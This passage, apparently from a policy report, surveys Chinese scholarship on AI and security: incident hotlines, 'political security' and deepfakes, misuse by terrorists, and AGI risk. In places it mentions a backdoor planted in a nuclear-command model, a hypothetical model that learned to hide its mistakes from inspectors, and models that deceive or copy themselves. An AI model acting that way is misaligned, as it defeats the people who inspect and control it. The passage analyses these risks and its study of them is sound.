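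If Qi is right about motives, talking will achieve less than diplomats hope, and his main practical proposal is suitably modest. He wants a channel for AI incidents that would establish whether an anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading. It would not try to settle the crisis or decide who was to blame. The two sides would exchange a short message giving the time, the sector affected, how confident they are about the source, any signs of deception and what they have done to contain the anomaly.

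In the hypothetical waterworks case, Washington could report that one of its models had strayed into the network at a certain hour and that engineers had shut it down. Under Qi's 2025 theory, the message would make a serious risk easier to identify, moving it towards the cooperative side of the table. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because an attacker could send the same one. An honest message might also reveal how the American system works.

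Qi concedes that recognising a common risk is not enough to stop a cycle driven by suspicion. In his 2025 article, he had put more weight on such recognition as a way to bring rivals together.

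## Disinformation and political security

Some Chinese scholars worry more about how AI might affect people's loyalties than about how it might affect missiles. They fear that recommendation algorithms, chatbots and deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened) will weaken the political order from within, or give foreign governments a way to attack it. Western AI safety researchers also study manipulation, but they usually ask whether an AI system deceives its users or helps someone deceive voters, and seldom whether it makes citizens less attached to a ruling party.

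### What political security protects

Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic" concept of national security (总体国家安全观) in April 2014. It now covers about twenty fields, including territory, food, the deep sea and AI. Political security ranks first, and officials are supposed to stop problems in any other field from becoming political. For example, a bank failure is a financial risk, but it becomes a political one if depositors start to protest.

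A 2022 textbook for officials defines political security as safeguarding the Communist Party's rule and the socialist system. The book devotes a chapter to political security and to no other field, not even military security, according to the translators' introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*. Official doctrine also holds that the Party, the people and the country are inseparable, so whatever threatens the Party's rule threatens everyone. Readers who reject that premise will want to know whether each political danger a Chinese author describes threatens the country or only its government.

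### From video feeds to political danger

Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan (张 and 徐, 2022) apply the concept to AI in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI Affects Political Security and How to Govern the Risks"). They study public administration and political communication at the China University of Mining and Technology in Xuzhou. Their article came out in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, so by AI they mostly mean recommendation algorithms, social media bots and deepfakes. They define political security more broadly than the textbook does, as social stability and freedom from foreign interference in a state's sovereignty, territory, government, political system or ideology.

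The first danger they describe is conflict over cyber sovereignty, a state's right to run its part of the internet without outside interference. They argue that technologically advanced countries will be tempted to push into other countries' networks, and cite PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. But PRISM is better evidence of what intelligence agencies want than of what AI adds. They also argue that deepfakes could mislead leaders during a confrontation. Their example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when Reuters found 30 misleading videos. By their own account, though, most of these showed protests from 2017 with false descriptions, which doesn't require AI.

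The second danger is that people drift away from the official ideology. Platforms track what each user likes and show them more of it, which creates an "information cocoon" (信息茧房), similar to what Western writers call a filter bubble. Platforms that earn money from attention now use algorithms to do much of the selection that editors used to do, and these algorithms favour sex, violence and jokes over serious political material. Foreign groups can use the same targeting to spread "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

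In this account, only the foreign groups have to lie. A student who spends every evening watching football highlights has drifted from the official ideology in Zhang and Xu's sense, even though the videos contain nothing false. Zhang and Xu offer no measurements showing that such drift has happened. Information cocoons could also help the Party, since a user who likes patriotic videos will be shown more of them.

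The third danger is that people identify less with their political institutions. Deepfakes can smear politicians, and bots can change what opinions seem normal. Governments that rely on biased data or badly fitted models may make poor decisions, and citizens who can't see how an algorithm works may distrust the officials who use it. This last part is the most convincing in the article and the closest to Western research on algorithmic bias. Zhang and Xu also cite a 2018 survey in which nearly 19 percent of Americans said they would not vote in the midterm elections because outsiders might compromise the voting system. This is an odd choice, because fear of election tampering is weak evidence about AI or about confidence in Chinese institutions.

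Some of the remedies these scholars propose would be familiar in any country, such as auditing algorithms, teaching people to recognise fakes and letting users change their recommendation settings. Others give the state more control over what people see. The scholars want officials to rebut rumours early, before people's first impressions become fixed, and to hold platforms responsible for the harmful content they spread, with heavier penalties for those that break the rules. They also concede that political risks have real causes and that governments should make society fairer. If grievances alienate people, closer supervision of video feeds won't do much to win them back.

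### How far international relations scholars agree

Scholars of public governance still use this idea. Zhan Guobin and Chen Yifan (詹 and 陈, 2025), in *公共安全视角下深度伪造风险的概念模型与生成机理* ("A Conceptual Model of Deepfake Risks"), describe deepfakes as a challenge to government credibility and a threat to national security. International relations scholars have taken up the part about foreign attack. A 2022 article by Liu Guozhu of Zhejiang University, which examines deepfakes through the holistic security concept, is one link between the disciplines. Zhang and Xu cite it, as do two 2025 articles in Peking University's international relations journal.

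*生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The Impact of Generative AI on International Security"), by Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (贾 and 王, 2025), is about cognitive warfare (认知战), which means trying to gain a political or strategic advantage by changing how people think. Jia and Wang take this definition partly from NATO. They argue that propaganda used to depend on human writers, who were slow and could rarely predict what would work. With generative AI, they argue, an attacker doesn't need to predict this and can instead release thousands of variants and let the audience select the few that spread, much as natural selection works on mutations.

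Hypothetical numbers illustrate how much volume could matter. If one message in 10,000 catches on, a team that writes 50 a day will wait about 200 days for a success, while a model that writes 100,000 a day will have about ten successes daily. This assumes that the model's messages are as good as the team's and that people's attention doesn't run out. Jia and Wang expect attention to suffer too, because easily produced falsehoods will bury reliable information and get into AI training data.

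As a test, they asked a DeepSeek model for ten false news reports about the discovery of alien life, and it wrote them with invented data and interviews. They didn't measure whether anyone would believe the reports. They also cite a Chinese experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT descriptions of 173 American foreign policy actions and found that its summaries made the United States look more justified. A chatbot can have such a slant even if nobody planned an attack.

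Jia and Wang are more original on relations between states. They argue that if the first flood of messages fixes the public's impression, each government has a reason to release its propaganda before its rivals do. Constant warnings about a foreign threat may also convince leaders that war is coming, and so make it more likely.

In these scholars' examples of cognitive warfare, the attacker is nearly always the United States or another Western country. The scholars count some claims as attacks without showing that the claims are false, such as reports of forced labour in China and the description of Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine. In March 2022, 141 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that deplored Russia's "aggression". If that judgement counts as cognitive warfare, the term also covers ordinary disagreement.

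In *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* ("Deepfakes and the New Image Age of International Politics"), Zhang Rui and Xiao Yi (张 and 肖, 2025) complain that other scholars treat every deepfake as disinformation. They sort deepfakes by purpose into promotional, entertaining, critical and deceptive images. A charity's video of the footballer David Beckham appealing for action against malaria in nine languages is promotional. The video calls in which an impostor posed as the mayor of Kyiv to speak with the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna were deceptive.

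Politics affects which images are judged to be disinformation. In 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, posted an artist's picture of an Australian soldier cutting a child's throat in Afghanistan. Australia called the picture false and demanded an apology. Zhang and Xiao use it to show that an image can enlighten people without depicting reality faithfully. A Chinese official would probably have called the picture false too if the soldier in it had been Chinese.

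Neither of these articles expresses Zhang and Xu's worry about citizens who prefer entertainment to ideology. Zhang and Xiao even welcome political entertainment made with deepfakes, partly because they think it lets ordinary people in different countries talk to each other without going through Western media companies.

### The state's part in the alarm

Su and Jia blamed the nuclear analogy for turning AI into a security issue. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government itself presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology, regime security needs and great-power rivalry make the message more persuasive.

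On this account, scholars are among the people the state wants to persuade. Zhang and Xu's article is consistent with this, as it opens with the Party congress held two months earlier and received funding from the National Social Science Fund. This does not show that they exaggerated, since scholars may sincerely share a fear that the government also finds useful.

Zeng warns that the strategy could damage China's own AI industry by making it inward-looking and nationalistic. After ChatGPT appeared, the government regulated generative AI, which Zeng attributes partly to fears for ideological and regime security, but it also kept promoting the technology. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing aims whose balance shifts with China's view of its own technological and economic strength. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong of Huaqiao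 University closely connect the two aims in *A Reshaped World?* (2023), where they treat leadership in AI as a source of both productivity and control over information. On this view, a government that worries about foreign influence has a reason to build its own chatbots as well as to restrict them.

### What deepfakes have done so far

Western research on deepfakes began with similar alarm. In 2019 the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that convincing forgeries would no longer need a film studio or a rich intelligence agency. They also described a "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. A 2023 Brookings report considered a scenario close to what Chinese writers fear from the United States, in which Russia inflames American racial divisions with a fake video of a white police officer shouting racist abuse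 while shooting an unarmed black man.

The actual effects up to 2024 were milder. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on Ukrainian television of President Zelensky announcing Ukraine's surrender, but it was soon exposed. Zhang and Xiao conclude that few deepfakes from Ukraine or Gaza misled decision-makers, partly because the real footage was shocking enough. Nathan Hamiel, writing for the World Economic Forum in *深度伪造带来的威胁与预期不同* ("The Threat from Deepfakes Is Not What People Expected"), notes that the predicted disruption of elections around the world did not happen.

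Fakes can do harm even when they don't change an election result. Zhang and Xiao cite a 2013 study, from before deepfakes, in which researchers showed nearly 5,300 people photographs of real and invented political events. About half said they remembered an invented event. Distrust of real footage may do more damage than belief in fakes. In Gabon, the government released a New Year video of President Ali Bongo after he had been out of sight for months following a reported stroke. Opponents called it a deepfake, and the video helped set off a military coup attempt. It later turned out to be genuine.

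This evidence gives some support to Zhang and Xu's claim that deepfakes erode political trust, but none to the idea that AI can direct a population's loyalties. It is also becoming outdated, since Zhang and Xiao wrote that a convincing video often took months to make, while Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS wrote in June 2026 that it took minutes.

### Dong Ting's proposal

In *Beyond Accusation*, an essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong discusses how China and the United States might handle disinformation together. Dong has noticed that although Chinese and American experts keep adding AI topics to their talks, disinformation hardly ever comes up except as an accusation.

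Dong argues that a false video can do its damage in hours, while forensic experts may need days or weeks to check it. When two governments distrust each other, each assumes the worst about anything unclear. Dong therefore wants them to work on "stability, not truth itself", and takes the Cold War hotline as a model. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in 1963. It gave leaders time to think in later crises, though it settled none of the two governments' disputes.

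Dong proposes three steps:

- The two governments would add an arrangement for fast-moving information incidents to their existing crisis channels, so that they could consult for a few hours before responding politically.
- They would make their technical standards for labelling content compatible, so that each could read where the other's AI-generated images came from and whether anyone had altered them.
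- Each would publish more official records and primary documents in machine-readable form, so that chatbots had credible sources on questions such as Taiwan or trade.

Suppose a video seems to show an American destroyer ramming a Chinese fishing boat. Beijing calls Washington, and both hold back their statements while the US Navy checks the ship's position. Chinese engineers find a label in the video showing that it came from an American video generator, and the crisis ends. If someone has removed the label, or used a tool that never added one, the engineers learn much less and the two governments have to rely on the phone call to resolve the crisis.

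The weak point is that the first step requires leaders to ask angry citizens to wait, which Dong admits they can hardly do. The Soviet and American leaders of 1963 didn't have to answer to millions of people who had just watched the collision on their phones. An agreed procedure might help, since a leader could point to a consultation already under way.

Dong doesn't define disinformation or ask either government to stop running covert influence campaigns. The essay also leaves out censorship. China blocks many foreign websites, so the phrase "global public information space" overstates how global that space is.

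Dong also does not explicitly separate fabricated content from unwelcome content. The second step comes close, because a label can show that a video is synthetic without judging its message. The first could apply to an authentic video that embarrasses one side, though a short delay would do little harm if nobody deleted the video. The third is the most open to abuse, because Dong wants official material to counter "low-quality content" in chatbots' answers but does not say how to judge quality. Official records could correct a wrong date, but they could also crowd out a dissident's accurate account, especially if AI companies had to give them priority, which Dong does not propose.

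### Censorship and self-defence

Critics object that "political security" is a respectable name for censorship, and the 2022 textbook supports them. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's summary, it tells officials that when mass protests follow online outrage, "hostile forces" have planned them in advance, and that in ideological conflict there is "no way to compromise". Officials who reason this way don't need to check whether a complaint is true, because they treat the complaint itself as evidence of a plot. AI gives them another reason to monitor what people read and write.

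Chinese authors can reply that every state protects its political process. American officials worry about Russian interference, and in 2019 a US Senate committee backed a bill that would require the government to assess the threat from deepfakes every year. Zhang and Xiao add that US Special Operations Command later listed deepfakes among the technologies it wanted to acquire. A Chinese official therefore has reason to expect foreign governments to use this technology.

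The reply justifies defence against forgery and secret foreign campaigns, but not protecting a ruling party from criticism. Laws that protect an election leave voters free to remove the government, whereas political security in the textbook's sense exists to keep the Party in power. A foreign agent who forges ballots and a citizen who argues for a different system would both threaten it.

Chinese and American experts could still discuss a fairly narrow class of cases without settling that argument, including forged orders from military commanders, impostors in official video calls and synthetic footage of clashes between the two countries' forces. To keep criticism out, they could ask whether a government would still object to an item if everyone knew who had made it and how. A forged order would no longer deceive people who knew its origin, but a government would still object to an article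 about forced labour, so the article would stay off the agenda.

They would also have to guard against a government calling a genuine video fake. Labels that journalists and independent researchers can read would help with this, but a private hotline between two governments would not.

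## Misuse, loss of control and artificial general intelligence

AI lets a small group produce propaganda and other things more cheaply. In February 2026, CISS held two sets of talks in Munich, one with Brookings and one with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Both covered the danger that terrorists or criminals will use advanced AI. A month later, CISS published *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), a collection of six essays in Chinese.

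Western AI safety researchers usually separate misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, from loss of control. The six essays are almost entirely about misuse.

### How a small group could do harm

Lu Chuanying, whose essay opens the collection, gives several reasons why misuse would appeal to such groups. They don't need to train a model, because they can download one or pay for access. The victims and their governments bear the damage from an attack. AI-assisted attacks are also hard to trace, so the attackers have little reason to fear retaliation, and they can work from countries with weak enforcement. Lu also warns that a group could plant a hidden backdoor in an AI model inside a nuclear command system and use it for blackmail. This would require access to some of the best-guarded computers in the world, and Lu cites no source for it or for anything else in the essay.

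Xiao Qian lists four areas of concern: cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, and drones or other machines that AI helps to steer. On weapons, Xiao argues that a model can reduce the training needed for dangerous experiments by gathering and explaining scattered knowledge, though it doesn't supply the weapon itself. Xiao cites OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4, in which a model without safeguards helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than ordinary searching did. The other main source is a December 2025 RAND report, whose researchers questioned three models from 2024 and got fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

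These tests measured what the models could explain, so they don't establish that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. Xiao also points out that the users in the tests were fictional, and the models were old by March 2026. Xiao's more recent evidence comes from the International AI Safety Report, which found that several companies releasing models in 2025 added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration, but ruling out the risk would have been more convenient for the companies.

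The evidence on hacking is stronger. Xiao cites companies' own findings that attackers already use their tools. A few weeks after the essays appeared, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws.

Sun Chenghao of CISS is the only contributor to collect cases of terrorists using AI. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, supporters of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader announcing the attack. The year before, the Islamic State's media arm had published a guide to using generative AI safely. Sun also describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of talking to a chatbot girlfriend that encouraged his fantasies.

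Sun calls terrorists' use of language models scattered and experimental, and says it has not fundamentally changed terrorism. But a few pages later he says the models are giving terrorist groups almost the propaganda, recruitment and fighting power of a state. His cases support the claim about propaganda and, to some extent, recruitment, but not the claim about fighting power. For some of his examples he relies on a web page from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's anti-terrorism body that summarises American experts' views.

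Qi Haotian's essay argues that the worst dangers arise when AI combines with weaknesses that already exist. For example, an AI tool for designing biological molecules is most dangerous where laboratories have little supervision, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. If Qi is right, nobody can measure the danger by testing the model alone, and a government might reduce it more by inspecting laboratories than by regulating chatbots.

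### Where perceptions of risk differ

Xiao thinks experts in different countries now agree that cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term risks, that weapons of mass destruction are an unlikely risk with extreme consequences, and that humans must keep meaningful control. They still disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's intentions or by its effects on the whole system.

Suppose a company publishes an open model that is good at virology. Someone who looks at intentions will consider the company harmless and worry about the terrorist who downloads the model, while someone who looks at the system will count the release itself as a risk because the company cannot know who will download the model.

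Xiao connects this disagreement to the shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" in Britain and the United States. Xiao translates "AI security" as *anquanhua*, the word for securitisation, which makes the shift sound worse in Chinese than in English. Chinese readers learn that governments have begun to exaggerate threats, whereas the English term conveys a new stress on crime and national security. The passage also supports Zhao Xingyu's complaint about *anquan*, because readers can tell that the British institute changed its name only from the English in brackets.

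Xiao objects that once governments discuss AI mainly as a matter of national security, it becomes part of their rivalry and they cooperate less. Xiao asks them to define narrowly which AI risks threaten national security and leave the rest open to cooperation. Xiao can't be objecting to national security as a subject, since terrorism is a national security problem too.

### Remedies at home

Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes how China tries to prevent misuse. China has no single AI law and relies on separate laws covering cybersecurity, data, personal information and biosafety, along with state supervision, company responsibility, industry self-regulation and complaints from the public. Companies must label AI-generated content and report serious security incidents. Eighteen companies disclosed 43 safety practices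 in 2025 under a set of voluntary commitments. Li also wants limits on deploying high-risk models.

Many of Li's examples have little to do with terrorism. Of the social media platforms he describes, Weibo looks for tutorials on prohibited AI products, and Xiaohongshu trains its model to answer medical and financial questions better. Li gives no evidence that any of the measures has prevented an attack. He also defines non-state actors broadly, including companies, universities and charities as well as armed groups, and he lists attempts to split the country among the dangers. With such broad definitions, a policy against misuse could easily become a policy for protecting political security.

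Open models are the hardest case, and a sensitive one for China because its best models are open. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, who attended the Munich meetings, reports in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) that European and American experts raised the safety of open models on nuclear, biological and chemical subjects. Jiang admits that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing any safety evaluation, which put the Chinese side at a disadvantage in the debate.

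Xiao proposes deciding which capabilities to release one by one, rather than arguing over whether models should be "open" or "closed". Developers could openly release general reasoning and help with programming, but restrict models that have shown weapons-related abilities or advanced deception. They would test open models with outside experts before release and widen access in stages. Many Western researchers recommend something similar. But these capabilities may be hard to separate. Anthropic attributed its model's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, which Xiao would release.

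Sun goes further and wants multilateral export controls on powerful models and key equipment. He also wants cloud companies to check who their customers are. He cites the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule as a partial precedent, though Su and Jia condemned that rule as Cold War thinking, and Washington had announced that it would withdraw it ten months before Sun's essay came out. Sun concedes that such rules mostly serve to win a technological competition, but thinks they also keep models away from users nobody can identify. He says each government should start with the open-source companies in its own country and hold them responsible for models they have already released. It isn't clear how the companies could meet that duty, since a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

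### Remedies between governments

Lu proposes a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. The treaty would set minimum standards for reviewing open models and create a fund to help poorer countries comply. The comparison fits the companies that train frontier models much better than it fits the people who copy and modify those models, because the companies are few and easy to find, much like the manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals.

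Qi and Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, had already published versions of their essays in English, as replies to an American proposal. In *AI risks from non-state actors* (Chan, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), Kyle Chan suggests that the two countries agree on common restrictions on model outputs about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. He also wants them to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline for attacks disguised as the other country's work. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports this but doubts it will be enough, because laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than missile sites.

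Qi accepts Chan's ideas on three conditions. Cooperation should deal with specific dangers and leave political values aside. It should begin with small steps, such as each country adopting similar safeguards on how AI answers chemical and biological questions. It should not hold back poorer countries' development.

Zheng doubts that two countries are enough, because terrorists will look for the least regulated system anywhere. He wants a form of non-proliferation for AI, run through the United Nations, in which each state is responsible for the companies and individuals on its territory, as in the nuclear system. His English version calls for restricting non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the inputs they need, while his Chinese version calls for restricting the most dangerous *uses*. The difference may only be loose translation, but limits on access would affect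 open models and chips, while limits on use might affect neither.

Governments have since taken up the subject. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) notes in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Of the risks discussed in this literature, misuse by third parties therefore has the most diplomatic support, whatever the strength of the evidence on poliovirus.

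### Lu Chuanying's two paths to AGI

AGI is harder for international relations scholars to analyse than misuse, which involves someone who intends harm. The AGI danger that most worries AI safety researchers is a system that does harm without anyone telling it to. Lu's second essay of 2026, in the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to analyse AGI, and it takes a different approach.

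Lu starts with a dispute over how to reach AGI. Some researchers think it will require a new understanding of how intelligence works, while much of the industry expects to get there by giving current kinds of models more data and computing power. In Lu's view, both camps wrongly assume that the state only has to support or regulate what companies do. No one knows which method will work, when, or how it will affect society, and companies left to themselves may all pursue the same one. He wants governments to make long and risky research affordable and politically acceptable, without choosing the technology themselves.

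He then compares how the two countries have gone about it:

| | United States: "model-centric path" | China: "general-purpose infrastructure path" |
|---|---|---|
| Main effort | Better frontier models, from a few large companies | Computing networks, data systems and uses of AI across the economy |
| The state's role | Strategy, basic research and safety regulation | Overall coordinator |
| Strengths | Fast innovation, influence over global standards | Stability and control |
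| Risks | Dependence on one technical route, concentrated computing power and data, little room to change course | Rising coordination costs, unpredictable timing of breakthroughs |

Lu insists that neither path is better, but he assigns them very different kinds of risk. He says that concentration in the United States makes ethical and security problems worse, whereas China's path might be slow and expensive. He doesn't list an AGI escaping human control as a risk of either path. He says the state should keep the social risks manageable, but doesn't explain which risks or how. He concludes that AGI has become "a critical testing ground for assessing states' institutional coordination capabilities", so he is treating it as a question of state capacity. The essay cites American and Chinese policy documents but no research on AGI's dangers.

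Including those dangers might change the result of the comparison. Suppose both countries have equally capable models that learned in training to hide their mistakes from inspectors. The American company runs its model on its own servers and can switch it off in an afternoon, much as Anthropic did in June. In China, engineers have built the model into thousands of factories, ports and power stations, so the operators have to find and replace every copy while keeping the ports open. But if the factories use many different models, one hidden fault will not affect them all. Whether China's path is safer depends on how varied the models are, which Lu doesn't discuss.

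Lu's two essays are also somewhat at odds. In March, he warned that the spread of AI lets terrorists acquire dangerous abilities cheaply, but in June he counted the spread of AI among the advantages of China's approach. He could reply that installing AI in a factory under state coordination is very different from letting anyone download it, but Chinese companies do both, often with the same models.

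Lu said at the Shanghai Forum in May that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are generally too optimistic, according to *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (Lu, 2026). The evidence of 2026 makes it harder to defend leaving loss of control for later, which would be reasonable if Lu is right. Chan noted in January that a few hundred dollars bought access to models that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and programmed better than almost any human, and Anthropic's Mythos model followed in April.

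The contrast between the two countries may also be too sharp. Lu himself says their paths may eventually converge. Researchers at CSET agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Zhu Songchun, one of China's best-known AI scientists, wants the country to try several routes to general AI at once, including models of human cognition. Zhu sees the race as a struggle to control the narrative as well as a technological competition, according to the title of an interview in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

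### Fu Ying on the duties of great powers

Fu Ying writes more about humanity's future than Lu does, though largely through other people's ideas. Her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* mainly discusses *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. She shares their worry that AI can reach correct answers without showing how. She also takes up their point that people who have seen war can come to reject it, while a machine only follows its rules and looks for the best result. She mentions neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI may one day control human beings, but does not examine how that could happen or how likely it is.

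She herself argues that China and the United States have a responsibility to cooperate because they lead the world in AI and their choices affect everyone. If they fail to do so, she warns, "humanity will pay the price". The principle is sensible, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and their own governments can regulate them directly.

But Fu applies it unevenly. She criticises Washington for restricting technology and for being reluctant to discuss AI governance, a complaint that the agreement of May 2026 has made partly out of date. Her account of China lists principles, initiatives and regulations from 2019 onwards, but no failures. This records what the government has promised. A better test of responsibility would be whether Chinese companies publish safety evaluations of their models, and according to Jiang some of them don't. Fu's essay also raises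 more questions than it answers, which is her own criticism of *The Age of AI*.

### Tang and Pang on the missing human being

Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun, both professors at Peking University, think AI has exposed a fault in their discipline. International relations theorists talk about states as if they were people with desires and fears, but they reduce these people to what Tang and Pang call 质点人, "point-mass people". Just as a physicist can treat a planet as a point with only mass, a theorist treats a state or a leader as a point with only interests, and regards compassion, memory and doubt as sources of error.

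AI has now produced something like this perfectly rational actor, and people find it alarming. Tang and Pang observe that engineers try to make the optimising machine safer by training it on feedback from ordinary, flawed humans. Engineers want the machine to learn what theorists had dismissed as human error.

Unusually for this literature, Tang and Pang say outright that AI's existential risk should be a core question for the discipline. They cite two standard Western books on it, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. But they stretch the term, taking human "existence" to mean biological survival and, more important in their view, what makes people human. The dangers they describe therefore include both autonomous weapons escalating a war and people letting algorithms choose their reading, shopping and friends until they lose the habit of judging for themselves.

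Their best example is the Cuban missile crisis. They credit the escape from nuclear war less to clever bargaining between Washington and Moscow than to individuals at sea and in the air who followed their own judgement. If that is right, replacing such people with machines would remove a safeguard that doesn't appear in any theory of deterrence. But a single crisis can't show how often human judgement helps, and people under pressure also make terrible decisions.

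The weaker part of Tang and Pang's essay is the long argument that AI can never have real benevolence or wisdom because it lacks free will, a body and inner experience. Even if this is true, it does little to settle whether AI is dangerous. Russell worries about a machine that very competently pursues a badly specified goal, which requires neither free will nor malice. Their remedy, a "people-centred" system of global governance, also gives diplomats little to propose.

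Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), also at Fudan, discuss extinction more directly in *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence"). They trace the danger to AI systems whose goals diverge from human ones. They think extinction could come through changes in warfare or the climate, though the technology still faces obstacles before then. But they also treat biased algorithms and lost jobs as present-day results of the same problem. Their article appeared in a technical journal on smart devices, where few of their colleagues would have seen it.

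In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), the Chinese philosopher Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) reject the International AI Safety Report's method of assessing risk, which treats AI as a tool whose risks experts can identify, measure and manage. They argue that superintelligence would also change the people who measure the risks. They propose an "ethicist AI" that works under a kind of contract with humans and suspends any conflict until people have decided it. The proposal assumes that a superintelligence would respect the suspension, which safety researchers doubt.

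### What the computer scientists say

Chinese computer scientists have been blunter. In May 2024 *Science* published a warning about extreme AI risks, including "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua co-wrote it with Bengio, Hinton and others, including the technology policy scholar Xue Lan. Xue's school announced the article in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (Tsinghua SPPM, 2024). Xue is the clearest link between these scientists and the people who advise the government.

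Logogram traces the views of three other scientists over several years. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was already writing about machines that might surpass the human brain. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of the two would rise at 45 degrees. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of AI while it was still rudimentary, because neural networks behave in ways their makers can't predict.

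Scholars who warn clearly about AI risk don't always argue clearly. In a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, Huang and six co-authors use "consciousness" to mean sometimes a useful ability to learn like a human and sometimes a dangerous ability to evade control, as Logogram points out. Huang's academy has done little safety research, while Zhou's laboratory has done a lot. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

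In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and worried about losing control of it, whereas the CISS contributors worry about weapons and hardly discuss losing control. Better models account for some of the difference, since evidence about AI and biological weapons barely existed in 2022. Professional training probably accounts for more, because engineers often see systems fail with no enemy involved, while international relations scholars are used to looking for an actor with a motive.

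Politics may also play a part. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on countries to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, so a scholar who writes about misuse is developing an official position. Anyone who writes seriously about loss of control will eventually have to ask whether laboratories, including Chinese ones, should slow down. In their June 2026 essays, Xiao and Sun name loss of control among the risks the two countries share, but neither explains how it might happen.

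### The 2024 comparison, and what has changed

In an earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for these concerns in public statements by American and Chinese scientists, officials and policymakers. They began by searching for the Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find related terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment".

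One study found similar fears in China and the United States. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Zhang Yaqin compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In the same document, the committee warned against content that violates "core Socialist values", a concern with no American equivalent in the study.

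The study can't show how common such views were, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. The two samples also differ, since the Americans quoted are mostly members of Congress and experts testifying to them, while the Chinese are scientists and engineers. None of the Chinese people quoted is a scholar of international relations, so the study isn't evidence that such scholars shared the scientists' fears.

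Some of the background in Wasil and Durgin's paper is now out of date. They noted that China had no AI safety institute, but the China AI Safety and Development Association has since appeared. They also described most Chinese language models as well behind American ones. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems that anyone can download, and calls those systems a serious threat to American national security. Sun, writing in Beijing three months earlier, also wanted tighter control over who can obtain powerful open models, but his concern was their use by terrorists.

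## International rules and the right to develop

Tighter control over powerful models would also determine which countries can use them. Bengio considers wide access to such models a source of risk. Many Chinese international relations scholars also see danger in lacking access and in having to follow rules that other countries wrote.

### Why falling behind counts as a danger

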